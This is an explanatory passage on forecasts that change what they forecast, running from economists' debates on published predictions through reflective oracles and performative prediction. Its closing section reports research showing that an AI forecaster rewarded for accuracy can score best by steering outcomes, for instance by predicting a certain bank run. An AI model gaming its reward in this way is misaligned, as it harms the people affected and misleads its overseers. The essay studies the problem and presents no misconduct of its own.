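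- If they always expect what happened the day before, they expect 70 per cent and only 30 per cent take the bridge. The next day it is 70 again, and the swings never end.
- If they move their expectations a quarter of the way towards what happened, they expect 40 per cent and then 45. The share that takes the bridge goes from 70 to 60 to 55 per cent and approaches 50.

In the second case, a forecast of 50 per cent eventually comes true whether or not anybody believes it. The forecaster needs to know people's limits, but not how they form expectations. Palacio-Vera adds that this works only if there is a single equilibrium and people reach it before conditions change.

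This result is useful for traffic, but it addresses a different question from Grunberg and Modigliani's, which was whether a forecast can stay correct once people react to it. Palacio-Vera's commuters would reach 50 per cent even without a published forecast, so the forecast comes true because its influence wears off. Voters in an election cannot keep revising their choices each day until the forecast is correct.

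If everyone is a "tracker", the forecaster's credibility matters most, because people's belief in a forecast makes it come true. Suppose people only partly believe him, and he knows that the share who cooperate will be exactly half the share he announces. In Palacio-Vera's example, he announces that seven-eighths of the group will cooperate but privately expects seven-sixteenths, so his private forecast is right and his public one is wrong. The only announcement that could come true is that nobody will cooperate.

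### Forecasts based on uncertain data

So far the forecaster has known everything about the market except, perhaps, how people react. Real forecasters also face uncertainty, and can only give the right odds for the information they have. Jordan showed in 1980, in a model where people exchange goods under uncertainty, that a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

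A simple example, not Jordan's, suggests how this can happen. Suppose that either a town has a festival this month, which raises today's demand for grain, or a frost has struck, which will make next year's harvest poor. The two are equally likely. Before grain merchants react to any forecast, the price of a sack is $25 with a festival and $20 with a frost. A forecaster sees only today's price and publishes the chance of a poor harvest. If merchants hear that a poor harvest is certain, they buy grain to store, which raises the price by $5. If they hear that the chance is one half, they buy less and the price rises by $2.50.

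Suppose a forecaster can tell a festival from a frost by the price, and publishes correct forecasts. With a festival, the price stays at $25. With a frost, merchants raise it from $20 to $25. The price is the same in both situations, so he can't tell them apart, which contradicts the assumption.

Suppose instead that he always publishes a chance of one half. The price is then $27.50 with a festival and $22.50 with a frost. Anyone who sees the price can tell which situation it is, so one half is not the right chance given the data he has.

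Any forecast based on today's price therefore fails. The forecaster can avoid this by ignoring the price and using only the long-run frequency of frosts, which makes one half the correct forecast. But that forecast leaves out the information that would have made it valuable. Jordan's result is more troubling than the example of the complacent voters because the amount the merchants add to the price rises smoothly, without jumps, with the published chance of a poor harvest.

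### Muth's rational expectations

In 1961 the economist John Muth, a colleague of Modigliani and Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, supposed that people in a market could arrive at the right price by themselves, whereas Grunberg and Modigliani's growers learned it from a forecaster. On his hypothesis, individual firms may be wrong, but their expectations are scattered around the prediction of economic theory.

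If growers in the potato market already expect the correct price of $53.33, they have no reason to change their plans when a forecaster publishes it, and they would not believe him if he published $50. The correct private and public predictions are then the same.

Muth concluded that a public prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense "will have no substantial effect on the operation of the economic system", in a passage quoted in Hoover and Young's *Rational Expectations* (2013), the transcript of a panel discussion on the fiftieth anniversary of his paper. He made an exception for predictions based on inside information. A forecaster who had discovered a disease in the seed potatoes, for example, could still change what growers planted.

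Muth argued that information is scarce and that the economic system generally does not waste it. Growers who ignore a better way of predicting prices lose money. This is a reason to expect potato growers to be roughly right about prices, since they see a new one every year. There is less reason to expect people to be right about events they experience once or twice in a lifetime, such as a depression.

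Simon was not persuaded. Robert Lucas, who later made rational expectations central to macroeconomics, told the panel about a strange paragraph in Muth's paper. In it, Muth cites Simon for the view that theories that assume rationality cannot explain what economists observe, and says that his own hypothesis rests on exactly the opposite view. Lucas was struck that such a shy young man had challenged the most respected professor in the school. Polakow and colleagues note that Modigliani also thought poorly of rational expectations, although Muth had built on his proof.

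Critics object that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved only that reactions *need not* spoil a forecast, whereas economists after Muth assumed that they do not. This is a fair description. Muth assumed that people already expect the figure that would come true. That is a claim about what people know, and it needs its own evidence. Muth accepted this, and when the economist Michael Lovell obtained the actual forecasts of 135 American manufacturers, Muth told him which tests to run on them.

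Muth's claim about public predictions also requires the theory to have a single solution. In the election with three correct forecasts, a voter could know every other voter's limit and still not know whether to expect 30, 50 or 70 per cent. A published forecast would tell her what the others were likely to expect, so it could have a large effect even if everybody was perfectly rational. In the 1980s economists studied "sunspot" equilibria in economies of this sort, so named because the outcome can depend on something as irrelevant as sunspots if people expect one another to react to it.

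Another difficulty is how people come to know the theory. *Hayek and Rational Expectations* (2017) points out that Muth introduced rational expectations for single markets, where people need to foresee only one price. Macroeconomists later applied the idea to whole economies. Neil Wallace, one of those macroeconomists, remembered Muth's dictum as "model the agents as if they know the model" and wondered whether it could be reconciled with the fact that somebody has to discover the model. Morgenstern had made much the same complaint in 1935.

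### How strongly people react to polls

Muth's argument does not carry over easily to elections, since a voter loses nothing by being wrong about who will win. Whether published polls are hard to get right therefore depends on how voters react to them in practice.

Researchers tested this online with 234 Americans in the winter of 2011–12. They asked how likely each person would be to vote in a referendum for bringing troops home from Afghanistan, for more free trade agreements, and for public funding of election campaigns. After some unrelated questions, they told each person what share of Americans supposedly supported each policy in polls, and asked again. They had picked these shares at random, from 20 to 80 per cent, and told participants so at the end.

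People moved towards the majority view. Those told that 80 per cent supported a policy ended up about 8 percentage points more favourable to it than those told that 20 per cent did. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, about 6 for Afghanistan and about 3.5 for campaign money, though the last two could be due to chance. People who already had strong opinions moved least. The researchers suspected that free trade stood out because it did not divide Americans neatly by party.

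An effect of 8 points over a range of 60 is about 0.13 points for each point in the poll. If voters reacted this strongly to a forecast that gave the mayor 55 per cent, she would get about 55.7, and the correct public forecast would be about 55.8. These differences are much smaller than the sampling error of a poll of 1,000 people, around three points. With reactions this weak, there would also be only one correct forecast.

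These figures are reassuring, but they come from a small experiment on policies, not candidates, and the researchers measured opinions immediately after a single exposure. They also fitted a straight line to the answers, which could hide a jump at 50 per cent, where the complacent supporters change their behaviour.

The direction of the reaction can also vary. Lammers and colleagues ran three studies with 1,424 participants in total. In the first, before the 2019 Polish parliamentary election, people with less political expertise tended to shift their voting intention towards the leading parties, while people more concerned with fairness tended to shift towards the trailing parties. In the other two studies, they manipulated expertise and concern for fairness in a simulated election. Low expertise strengthened the bandwagon effect, and concern for fairness strengthened the underdog effect.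 A pollster who has measured voters' reactions in one election therefore cannot assume they will be the same in another, where voters may know more about the candidates or feel that one is being treated unfairly.

Forecasts may also affect whether people vote. The blog post *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) discusses a standard formula, under which a person should vote if P × B + D > C. P is the chance that her vote decides the election, B is the benefit if her side wins, D is her satisfaction from voting itself, and C is the cost of voting. P is tiny in a large election, but if she cares about the whole country, B grows with the number of people affected, so P × B can still matter. If a good result is worth $100 to each of a million people and her chance of deciding it is one in a million, her vote is worth $100 on average. With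 ten million people, the total benefit is ten times larger and her chance is ten times smaller, so her vote is still worth $100.

The value of her vote depends on how close she expects the election to be. If a forecast shows that one side is almost certain to win, P falls and she may reasonably stay at home. If more of the leader's supporters than the opponent's do so, the leader loses votes even though nobody has changed their mind about the leader.

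## AI agents that model one another

Researchers who study future AI systems ran into Morgenstern's problem while trying to define an ideally intelligent machine. The best-known definition is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is an imaginary learner that starts without knowing what world it is in, receives observations and rewards, and chooses the actions it expects will earn the most reward. Nobody could build it, but it makes the problem of mutual prediction precise. Although AIXI can learn to predict any computer program, it cannot represent a world that contains an agent as powerful as itself.

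### A learner that leaves itself out

AIXI's hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating what it observes. Shorter programs start with more weight. A 10-bit program starts with 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight. As observations arrive, programs that predicted something else lose weight. AIXI then calculates which action would bring the most reward on average over the programs that remain.

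Suppose Anna is an AIXI agent and plays matching pennies with Ben every day. If Ben is an ordinary program, her list of hypotheses includes him from the start, and she learns to predict him. But AIXI is not a program, because weighing its hypotheses would require knowing what every program eventually outputs, or whether it runs forever without giving an answer, and no computer can work that out in general. So if Ben is also an AIXI agent, Anna's list does not contain him, and her beliefs lack a grain of truth. Nachbar found the same limit for a player who treats every program as possible.

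Even so, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that AIXI's total prediction error never exceeds that of any program on its list by more than a fixed amount. But the existing proofs that AIXI also *acts* well assume that the true world is on the list.

An obvious repair is to let AIXI explain its own actions with the same programs it uses to explain everything else. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tested this variant in a simple world that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the variant never comes to predict the repetition with reliably high confidence. A standard correction to its probabilities solves the problem in worlds without chance. The agent might also never choose these sequences, which Wyeth and Hutter picked to make learning as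 hard as possible.

### Agents inside the world they predict

Demski and Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treat AIXI's trouble as one case of a general difficulty for agents that are part of the world they model. They compare AIXI to Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy, by contrast, lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete model of it, and a complete model would have to include Emmy and the model in her head. Other people may also be modelling her.

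Their example of the resulting paradox is a map of a road still under construction. If the builders see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, no map can be right. They find the same paradox in rock-paper-scissors, a version of Morgenstern's chase with three choices instead of two, when both players want to win and can predict each other better than chance.

Demski and Garrabrant also discuss agents like Ruth, who do the opposite of whatever a predictor says they will do. An agent that would fulfill some predictions after hearing them has a different problem, because a predictor can steer it by choosing which of those predictions to announce.

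An agent that models itself can run into trouble even without an opponent. Suppose it must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and knows that it will take the $10. The probability that it takes the $5 is then zero, so calculating its expected payoff given that it takes the $5 requires dividing by zero. In one formal version, the agent looks for proofs about how much it would get from each choice. With enough time, it finds a valid proof that it would get nothing from taking the $10, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because in logic any statement of the form "if the agent takes the $10, then ..." is true when the agent does not take it.

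Game theory avoids the paradox in rock-paper-scissors by having each player choose each move with probability one third. Demski and Garrabrant find this unsatisfying because the theory assumes that players know each other's odds, and they want agents that learn them. They worry that developers may build powerful AI systems while still using confused concepts of what an agent is, but they do not claim that any particular one of these puzzles will cause a future system to fail.

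### How a reflective oracle works

Suppose Holmes and Moriarty are programs that can read each other's code. Holmes could predict Moriarty by running Moriarty's program. But if Moriarty's program begins by running Holmes's, each run starts another, and neither program ever chooses a station. Morgenstern imagined this same endless deliberation. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes Binmore's 1987 conclusion that a machine cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

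They tried to avoid this problem by giving every program access to an oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program ever stops. The usual kind of oracle can answer questions about ordinary programs but not about programs that consult that same oracle, while a *reflective oracle* can answer questions about both.

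A program that consults the oracle names a program and a threshold between 0 and 1. It asks whether the chance that the named program outputs 1 is above the threshold. The oracle follows three rules:

1. If the chance is above the threshold, it answers yes.
2. If the chance is below the threshold, it answers no.
3. If the chance is exactly equal to the threshold, it may answer at random, with any odds.

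A program can estimate the probability of another program's output to any precision by querying the oracle at successive thresholds. If the oracle returns yes at 1/2 and no at 3/4, for example, the probability is between the two.

The third rule prevents contradictions. A program could ask the oracle whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program's chance of outputting 1 is exactly one half, where the rule allows random answers. The psychologist could not avoid a contradiction with Ruth this way, because he had to name one drink.

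### Holmes and Moriarty consult the oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues' construction gives the same odds for the chase as von Neumann and Morgenstern found. In what follows, 1 stands for Dover and 0 for Canterbury. Rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1, which does not change either man's preferences, gives Moriarty 1 if he catches Holmes, 1/3 if Holmes escapes at Canterbury, and 0 if Holmes reaches the Continent. Holmes gets 0, 2/3 and 1, respectively.

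Each man has a comparison program. Holmes's runs Moriarty's program to see where Moriarty gets off, and then outputs 1 with a chance of

(Holmes's payoff at Dover − his payoff at Canterbury + 1) / 2.

This chance is above one half if Dover is better for Holmes and below one half if Canterbury is better. For example, if Moriarty goes to Dover, the chance is (0 − 2/3 + 1)/2 = 1/6. Moriarty's comparison program works the same way.

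| The other man gets off at | Chance that Holmes's program outputs 1 | Chance that Moriarty's program outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dover | 1/6 | 1 |
| Canterbury | 1 | 1/6 |

Each man then asks the oracle whether his comparison program has more than a one-half chance of outputting 1. He goes to Dover if the answer is yes and to Canterbury if it is no. Nothing runs forever, because each man's program stops after one question.

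Let *q* be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover, and *p* the probability that Holmes does. Holmes's comparison program outputs 1 with a chance of

*q*/6 + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 5*q*/6,

which is above one half if *q* is below 0.6. Moriarty's outputs 1 with a chance of

*p* + (1 − *p*)/6 = 1/6 + 5*p*/6,

which is above one half if *p* is above 0.4. Only one pair of odds obeys the oracle's rules:

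1. If *q* is above 0.6, the oracle must answer no to Holmes, so *p* = 0. It must then answer no to Moriarty, so *q* = 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If *q* is below 0.6, the oracle must answer yes to Holmes, so *p* = 1. It must then answer yes to Moriarty, so *q* = 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So *q* = 0.6. Moriarty's choice is therefore random, which the rules allow only if his question is exactly at the threshold, so *p* = 0.4.

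All the randomness here comes from the oracle, so neither man draws lots. If Moriarty asks the oracle the same question as Holmes, he learns only the odds of where Holmes will go, because the oracle draws a new answer each time.

The oracle also gives a strange explanation of why Holmes would keep to 40 per cent. He does whatever the oracle tells him, and has no reason to do otherwise because both stations are equally good. But the odds are right only because we defined the oracle to give consistent answers. Harsanyi tried to explain where the odds come from, while this construction assumes a device that supplies them.

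Fallenstein and colleagues proved that programs of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions according to its rules. They also proved that every equilibrium of such a game has an oracle that produces it. For the two friends who want to meet, one oracle sends both to Canterbury and another sends both to Dover. The friends can meet without a conspicuous clue only because they share an oracle.

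### Why such an oracle exists

The rules are useful only if an oracle can obey all of them at once, and the contrary program shows why one can. Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* is below one half, the rules require the oracle to answer yes with certainty. If *x* is above one half, they require it to answer no. On a graph of the required probability of yes against *x*, the line jumps from 1 to 0 at one half and misses the diagonal, where the required probability equals *x*. The complacent voters made every published forecast wrong in the same way. But when *x* is exactly one half, the rules permit any probability from 0 to 1. This adds a vertical line that crosses the diagonal, so the oracle can obey the rules by answering yes with probability one half.

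An oracle needs an answer for every program and every threshold, so we can treat a candidate oracle as an infinite list of probabilities. Each candidate determines how all the programs would behave if they consulted it, and that behaviour determines which lists the rules permit. A reflective oracle is a candidate that is among the lists it permits. Because a candidate can permit more than one list, Brouwer's theorem does not apply, so Fallenstein and colleagues used Shizuo Kakutani's generalisation of it, in a version that Ky Fan extended to infinite lists in 1952. This version guarantees that a reflective oracle exists because the rules meet three conditions. Every candidate permits at least one list, and any mixture of two lists permitted by the same candidate is also permitted by it. Finally, if a sequence of candidates and a sequence of lists they permit both converge, the limit of the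 candidates permits the limit of the lists.

This proof does not show how to find the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a procedure that approaches one. It assigns rough answers to the first few questions, runs the programs they ask about for a few steps, and checks whether any answer already breaks the rules. It then adds more questions, more steps and finer probabilities, and backtracks when it reaches a dead end. The answers eventually settle on those of a reflective oracle, but nobody can tell when a given answer has become accurate.

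### Players who can learn about their equals

Leike and colleagues wanted a large set of strategies that contains the best replies of players who consider every strategy in the set possible. Only small examples were known before. One uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play it every day, and each expects the other to cooperate until a certain day, or until somebody defects, and then to defect forever. The best reply is another strategy of this kind, so each player considers the other's actual strategy possible, a condition called a grain of truth. If they also consider it possible that the other copies their last move, the best reply is no longer in the set.

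The set that Leike and colleagues found contains every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out:

1. A program can list all of these strategies. Some programs may never give an answer, but the oracle fills in the missing probabilities, so every entry on the list is a complete strategy.
2. A program with the oracle can compute Anna's overall forecast, which is a weighted average of everything on the list.
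3. Anna can find her best reply to this forecast by asking the oracle which option is better, as Holmes does. So her best reply is on the list too, and Ben, who uses the same list, gives it some positive probability.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains why this does not contradict Nachbar. His proof requires that players who consider a random strategy possible also consider possible some definite strategy that it might produce. The new set does not meet this condition. It contains a contrary strategy, like the one that showed why no program can list every definite strategy, that differs from a different program on the list each day. If a definite strategy is number 17 on the list, the contrary strategy is certain to differ from it on day 17.

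Their answer to Foster and Young's theorem is less satisfying. The theorem needs payoffs from a continuous range, and programs can compute almost none of the numbers in such a range. The new set leaves out payoffs that can't be computed, so the oracle can adjust a player's forecasts until heads and tails are exactly equally good. The theorem therefore still applies if people's tastes vary continuously.

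Leike and colleagues also showed that a grain of truth does not guarantee good play when players do not know what game they are in. In their example, Anna and Ben play matching pennies without knowing the rules or even that there is another player. Anna repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while Ben always shows heads, so Anna wins two rounds in three. Each starts out nearly certain that any departure from this routine would end all rewards forever. Both can predict what happens, and either could win every round by changing, but neither ever does, so neither discovers the mistake.

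The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes players try things they would otherwise avoid. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1 in any game that a program can describe.

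Wyeth and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original players, who know the game and give best replies to their beliefs, and they supplied the proof. If Anna and Ben know that they are playing matching pennies and care little about the future, each eventually chooses heads about half the time without being told to randomise.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting agents predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. An agent's own choice can then be evidence about what a similar agent will do. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one AI system, each copy expects the other to choose as it does, so both cooperate. Under ordinary game theory, each should defect, because neither choice causes the other. Dupuy's Mary pays Peter for a similar reason, and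 the dispute about Newcomb's problem applies here too. But the case is more realistic for AI systems than for people, because a developer can run many copies of one model. The paper also uses reflective oracles to give its agents a grain of truth.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, showed that a predictor with a reflective oracle can learn a pattern in part of what it sees even if the rest follows no program. For example, it can learn that every second digit repeats the one before, whatever produces the other digits. The ordinary ideal predictor can fail at this, and the same failure occurred in Wyeth and Hutter's world of repeated actions.

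### What stays idealised

All of these agents have unlimited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant consider this a major limitation of reflective oracles, because such agents know every consequence of their beliefs, and no real reasoner does. Wyeth and Hutter consider the oracle version of AIXI an excellent approach to agents that are part of their world, but do not know how it would handle an agent that improves its own intelligence.

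The players must also share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify, though they suggest that members of a common culture might come close to sharing one. A shared oracle is implausible for two strangers at Victoria Station. If their oracles differed, Holmes might act on odds different from those Moriarty's oracle gives.

Real programs have limited time, so their chain of guesses about each other must end when one of them stops. Lewis and Richardson's arms race therefore describes them better than the oracle does, because a program with enough extra computing power can run its opponent's program to the end and act on the result. The theorems also guarantee good play only eventually, with no useful estimate of when.

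### Influence or resemblance

Judging by their reference lists, these papers draw clearly on game theory and hardly at all on Morgenstern's own argument. Fallenstein and colleagues cite Binmore but neither Morgenstern nor Foster and Young. Leike and colleagues cite Foster and Young, Nachbar, and Kalai and Lehrer, but neither Morgenstern nor Binmore. Demski and Garrabrant cite Kalai and Lehrer but not Morgenstern, Binmore, Foster and Young, or Nachbar. Wyeth and colleagues cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's book and Foster and Young, but not Morgenstern's 1935 paper.

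Wyeth and colleagues give an example similar to the chase in a footnote. In William Goldman's *The Princess Bride*, Vizzini tries to deduce which of two cups Westley has poisoned by asking what Westley expects him to think. Wyeth and colleagues note that this is the same game as matching pennies, but do not mention Holmes.

These researchers took the idea of a grain of truth and the impossibility results directly from game theorists. Morgenstern may have influenced them indirectly, since he helped to found the field, but they seem to have rediscovered his paradox independently by asking what happens when one program tries to run another. Some of them may have read him without citing him, but nothing in these papers depends on his 1935 argument.

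### Language models at matching pennies

Existing AI systems are much less capable predictors than these ideal agents. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, choose each word partly by chance, so one might expect them to be good at mixed strategies. Joshua Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six of them, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a lopsided version of matching pennies. In one case the earnings were as follows, with the row player's first:

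| | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row chooses Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

Row wants to match and Column wants to avoid a match. In equilibrium, Row chooses Top half the time, because that leaves Column indifferent. Column chooses Left only one time in eight, to offset the $80 prize Row can win when Column chooses Left. Row's large prize should therefore change Column's odds but not Row's.

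With prizes in this proportion, the models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of their answers as Row when they reasoned before answering. People make the same mistake, and 96 per cent of participants chose Top in an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt. A Column player who expects this can always choose Right, and Row then earns $10 each time instead of the equilibrium average of $18.75.

When both ways of matching gave Row the same payoff, the models nearly always picked whichever option the prompt listed first. Joshua Foster had listed each option first equally often, so the models chose Top about half the time, as they should, and their answers looked random when they were not.

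He also removed the opponent and told the models which odds to use, such as choosing one option with a probability of 1/4. None of them followed the odds reliably without help, even when they could see their earlier choices. A random number generator helped a great deal with this task, but most models remained exploitable in the game even with one. He cites Silva (2025), which found that models can state the equilibrium of matching pennies but fail to play it, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), which found that models settle on nearly the same choice every time.

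Each model in this experiment played once against a stranger, so the results show how well models randomise, not how well they predict an opponent. The models were also not the strongest available. But the results suggest that Morgenstern's paradox is not yet a practical problem for such models, because they are too predictable. Joshua Foster warns people who let a model make strategic decisions for them that an opponent who has studied one copy of the model may be able to predict the others.

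## AI forecasts that change what they forecast

Machine-learning systems now make many forecasts about individual people. A bank's model predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a video site's model predicts how long a visitor will watch each video. These forecasts can change what they predict. If the site displays a video prominently because its model predicts that people will watch it, more people will watch it. If the bank charges a risky-looking applicant more interest, the larger payments may make him default.

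In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt proposed a general framework for such cases and called it *performative prediction*. Until then, the standard theory of machine learning assumed that a model has no effect on the data it predicts.

### Stable models and optimal models

The symbol θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the framework, the data depend on the model, so *D*(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying the model θ. A loss function measures how wrong the predictions are, for example by squaring each error. Risk(θ, *D*) is the average loss of model θ on the data *D*.

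A model can be good in two senses:

- A model θ* is *stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θ* produces. That is, Risk(θ, *D*(θ*)) is lowest when θ = θ*.
- A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest loss when we judge each model on the data that it would itself produce. That is, it minimises Risk(θ, *D*(θ)).

A developer can tell from the data she has whether her model is stable, but usually not whether it is optimal, because she doesn't know what data other models would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

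Stability generalises Grunberg and Modigliani's condition R(P) = P. Suppose a model consists of a single forecast P, which leads to the outcome R(P). The forecast that best fits this outcome is R(P), so the model is stable exactly when R(P) = P. The forecast of $53.33 for potatoes is therefore stable, and it is also optimal because its error is zero. But if outcomes depend partly on chance, every forecast has some error, and the most accurate one may not be stable.

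An example in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* shows how far apart the two can be. A newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is *p*, the actual chance is

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

This equals *p* at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, so these three forecasts come true. We can work out the average squared error of each forecast:

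| Forecast chance of a run | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast of 100 per cent has the smallest error, even though it overstates the chance of a run, because it makes a run nearly certain and nearly certain events are easy to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by influencing the outcome *steering*, as opposed to *learning*, which means fitting the data as they are.

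Their survey presents performative prediction as a successor to the economic debate. It reports Morgenstern's view as being that forecasts necessarily invalidate themselves through their influence. This simplifies him a little, since his 1928 book also allowed for self-fulfilling forecasts. The survey also credits him with seeing that the strength of this influence depends on the forecaster's authority and reach, and on whether there is a monopoly forecast or several competing ones. Its account of the 1954 papers is accurate.

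Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that machine learning developed without drawing on this economic work, which suggests that computer scientists reached the problem largely on their own and recognised their predecessors later. They have since borrowed some of the economists' vocabulary. For example, the survey calls a change to a model "private" until the developer deploys it and "public" afterwards.

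Unlike Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster, who published one figure for everyone, a bank's model makes a separate prediction for each applicant, who may respond by changing the information he gives the bank. The model may also be too simple to predict well even if nobody reacts to it.

### What happens when developers retrain

When a model becomes less accurate, its developers usually collect new data, retrain it and deploy it again. This may change the data once more. The main theorem of the 2020 framework says that such retraining converges to a single stable model if

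ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how much the data change when the model's parameters change, γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β is how much a change in the data alters the slope of the loss. For a single forecast with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the outcome moves less than the forecast does. This holds in the potato market where the price is 80 − 0.5P, and the corrections there settled down. It fails where the price is 80 − 1.5P, and the errors grew.

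The strength of the reaction also matters for forecasts that come with a margin of error. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), the same quantity determines whether retraining converges and whether valid margins are achievable.

Retraining can fail completely when reactions are abrupt. In an example from the 2020 paper, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most one half and 0 if it is higher, as with the complacent voters who made every published poll wrong. A developer who retrains on the latest outcome alternates between forecasting 0 and 1 forever. Such jumps occur in practice, for example when a school gives extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so that two pupils with nearly the same forecast may have quite different prospects.

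Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that randomising solves this problem, as it did for Holmes and Moriarty. Suppose the developer fits each new forecast to all the outcomes so far, instead of only the latest. If she starts with 0, her forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on, approaching one half. If she then picks one of these forecasts at random each time, no fixed forecast would do noticeably better on the resulting data.

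Farina and Perdomo prove this for any training method whose average loss eventually matches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, as many common methods do. The result holds however people react to the forecasts. Finding a *single* stable model can be much harder. When reactions are strong, the problem is PPAD-complete, a class that also includes computing the equilibria of games. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method solves all such problems.

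The random mixture in the example is stable but nearly useless, like some forecasts that pass Perdomo's tests. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the same as that of always forecasting one half for a coin toss.

### Whether quality wins in the end

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) is more optimistic about models that strongly influence what they predict. He assumes that each outcome depends partly on the model and partly on a "stable signal" that the model cannot change. On a video site, this signal might be the quality of the video.

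Suppose people watch a video for as many minutes as its quality deserves, plus two minutes for every minute the model predicts they will watch. If a video deserves 10 minutes and the model first predicts 0, repeated retraining raises its prediction to 10 minutes, then 30, then 70, and so on without limit.

Hardt's remedy is a penalty on large predictions. With a penalty of a certain size, each prediction becomes one fifth of what the latest data suggest. Suppose the model starts out badly wrong:

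| Round | Prediction for the good video | Prediction for the mediocre video |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 4.60 |
| 3 | 3.12 | 2.84 |
| Eventually | 3.33 | 1.67 |

After three rounds the model ranks the videos correctly, even though it had more influence than quality did. Its predictions are still far too low, since people end up watching the good video for 16.7 minutes. Hardt accepts this because a site that only has to rank videos does not need to predict the minutes correctly.

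Retraining favors better videos only if promotion helps good and bad videos about equally. Suppose the mediocre video gains four minutes, rather than two, for every predicted minute, perhaps because its title is more tempting. Its prediction then settles at 5 minutes, and the model ranks it above the good one. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, and he notes that the result may then no longer point in the direction of the stable signal.

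Hardt also applies the idea to language models, which learn to predict text and now write some of the text that developers use to train later models. Other researchers have warned that this could lead to "model collapse", in which each generation loses more of the variety in human writing. Hardt calculates that a small supply of human text prevents this if each model learns its training data perfectly. If a tenth of the text in each round is human and the previous model wrote the rest, the gap between the model and human writing shrinks by 10 per cent per round, to about a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds.

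Developers who also keep all the old text make much slower progress. If each new batch has the same proportions, the gap after *t* rounds shrinks roughly as *t*<sup>−0.1</sup>, so reducing it to a tenth would take on the order of ten billion rounds.

### Rewarding an AI for accuracy

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building powerful systems as *oracles*, which answer questions but take no other action. These are unrelated to reflective oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that an oracle still affects the world through its answers, even though it seems safer than a system that can act by itself.

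Developers who want the newspaper's AI to forecast as accurately as possible would usually train it with a *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error. This kind of rule gives forecasters the best average score for reporting what they really believe, as long as the report does not change the outcome. In the bank example, the report does change the outcome, and the AI gets its best score by forecasting that a run is certain, which makes one almost certain, even if the AI has no aim of harming the bank.

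Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, who constructed the example, proved that under mild conditions the forecast with the best score almost never matches the resulting probability. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For questions with two possible answers, they found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast close to the resulting probability, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They also proved that no scoring rule can do this for questions with more than two answers.

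Honesty also does not ensure that an AI will choose the forecast that saves the bank. If the AI considers only forecasts that come true, 10 and 90 per cent have the same average error, so it cannot choose between them on accuracy.

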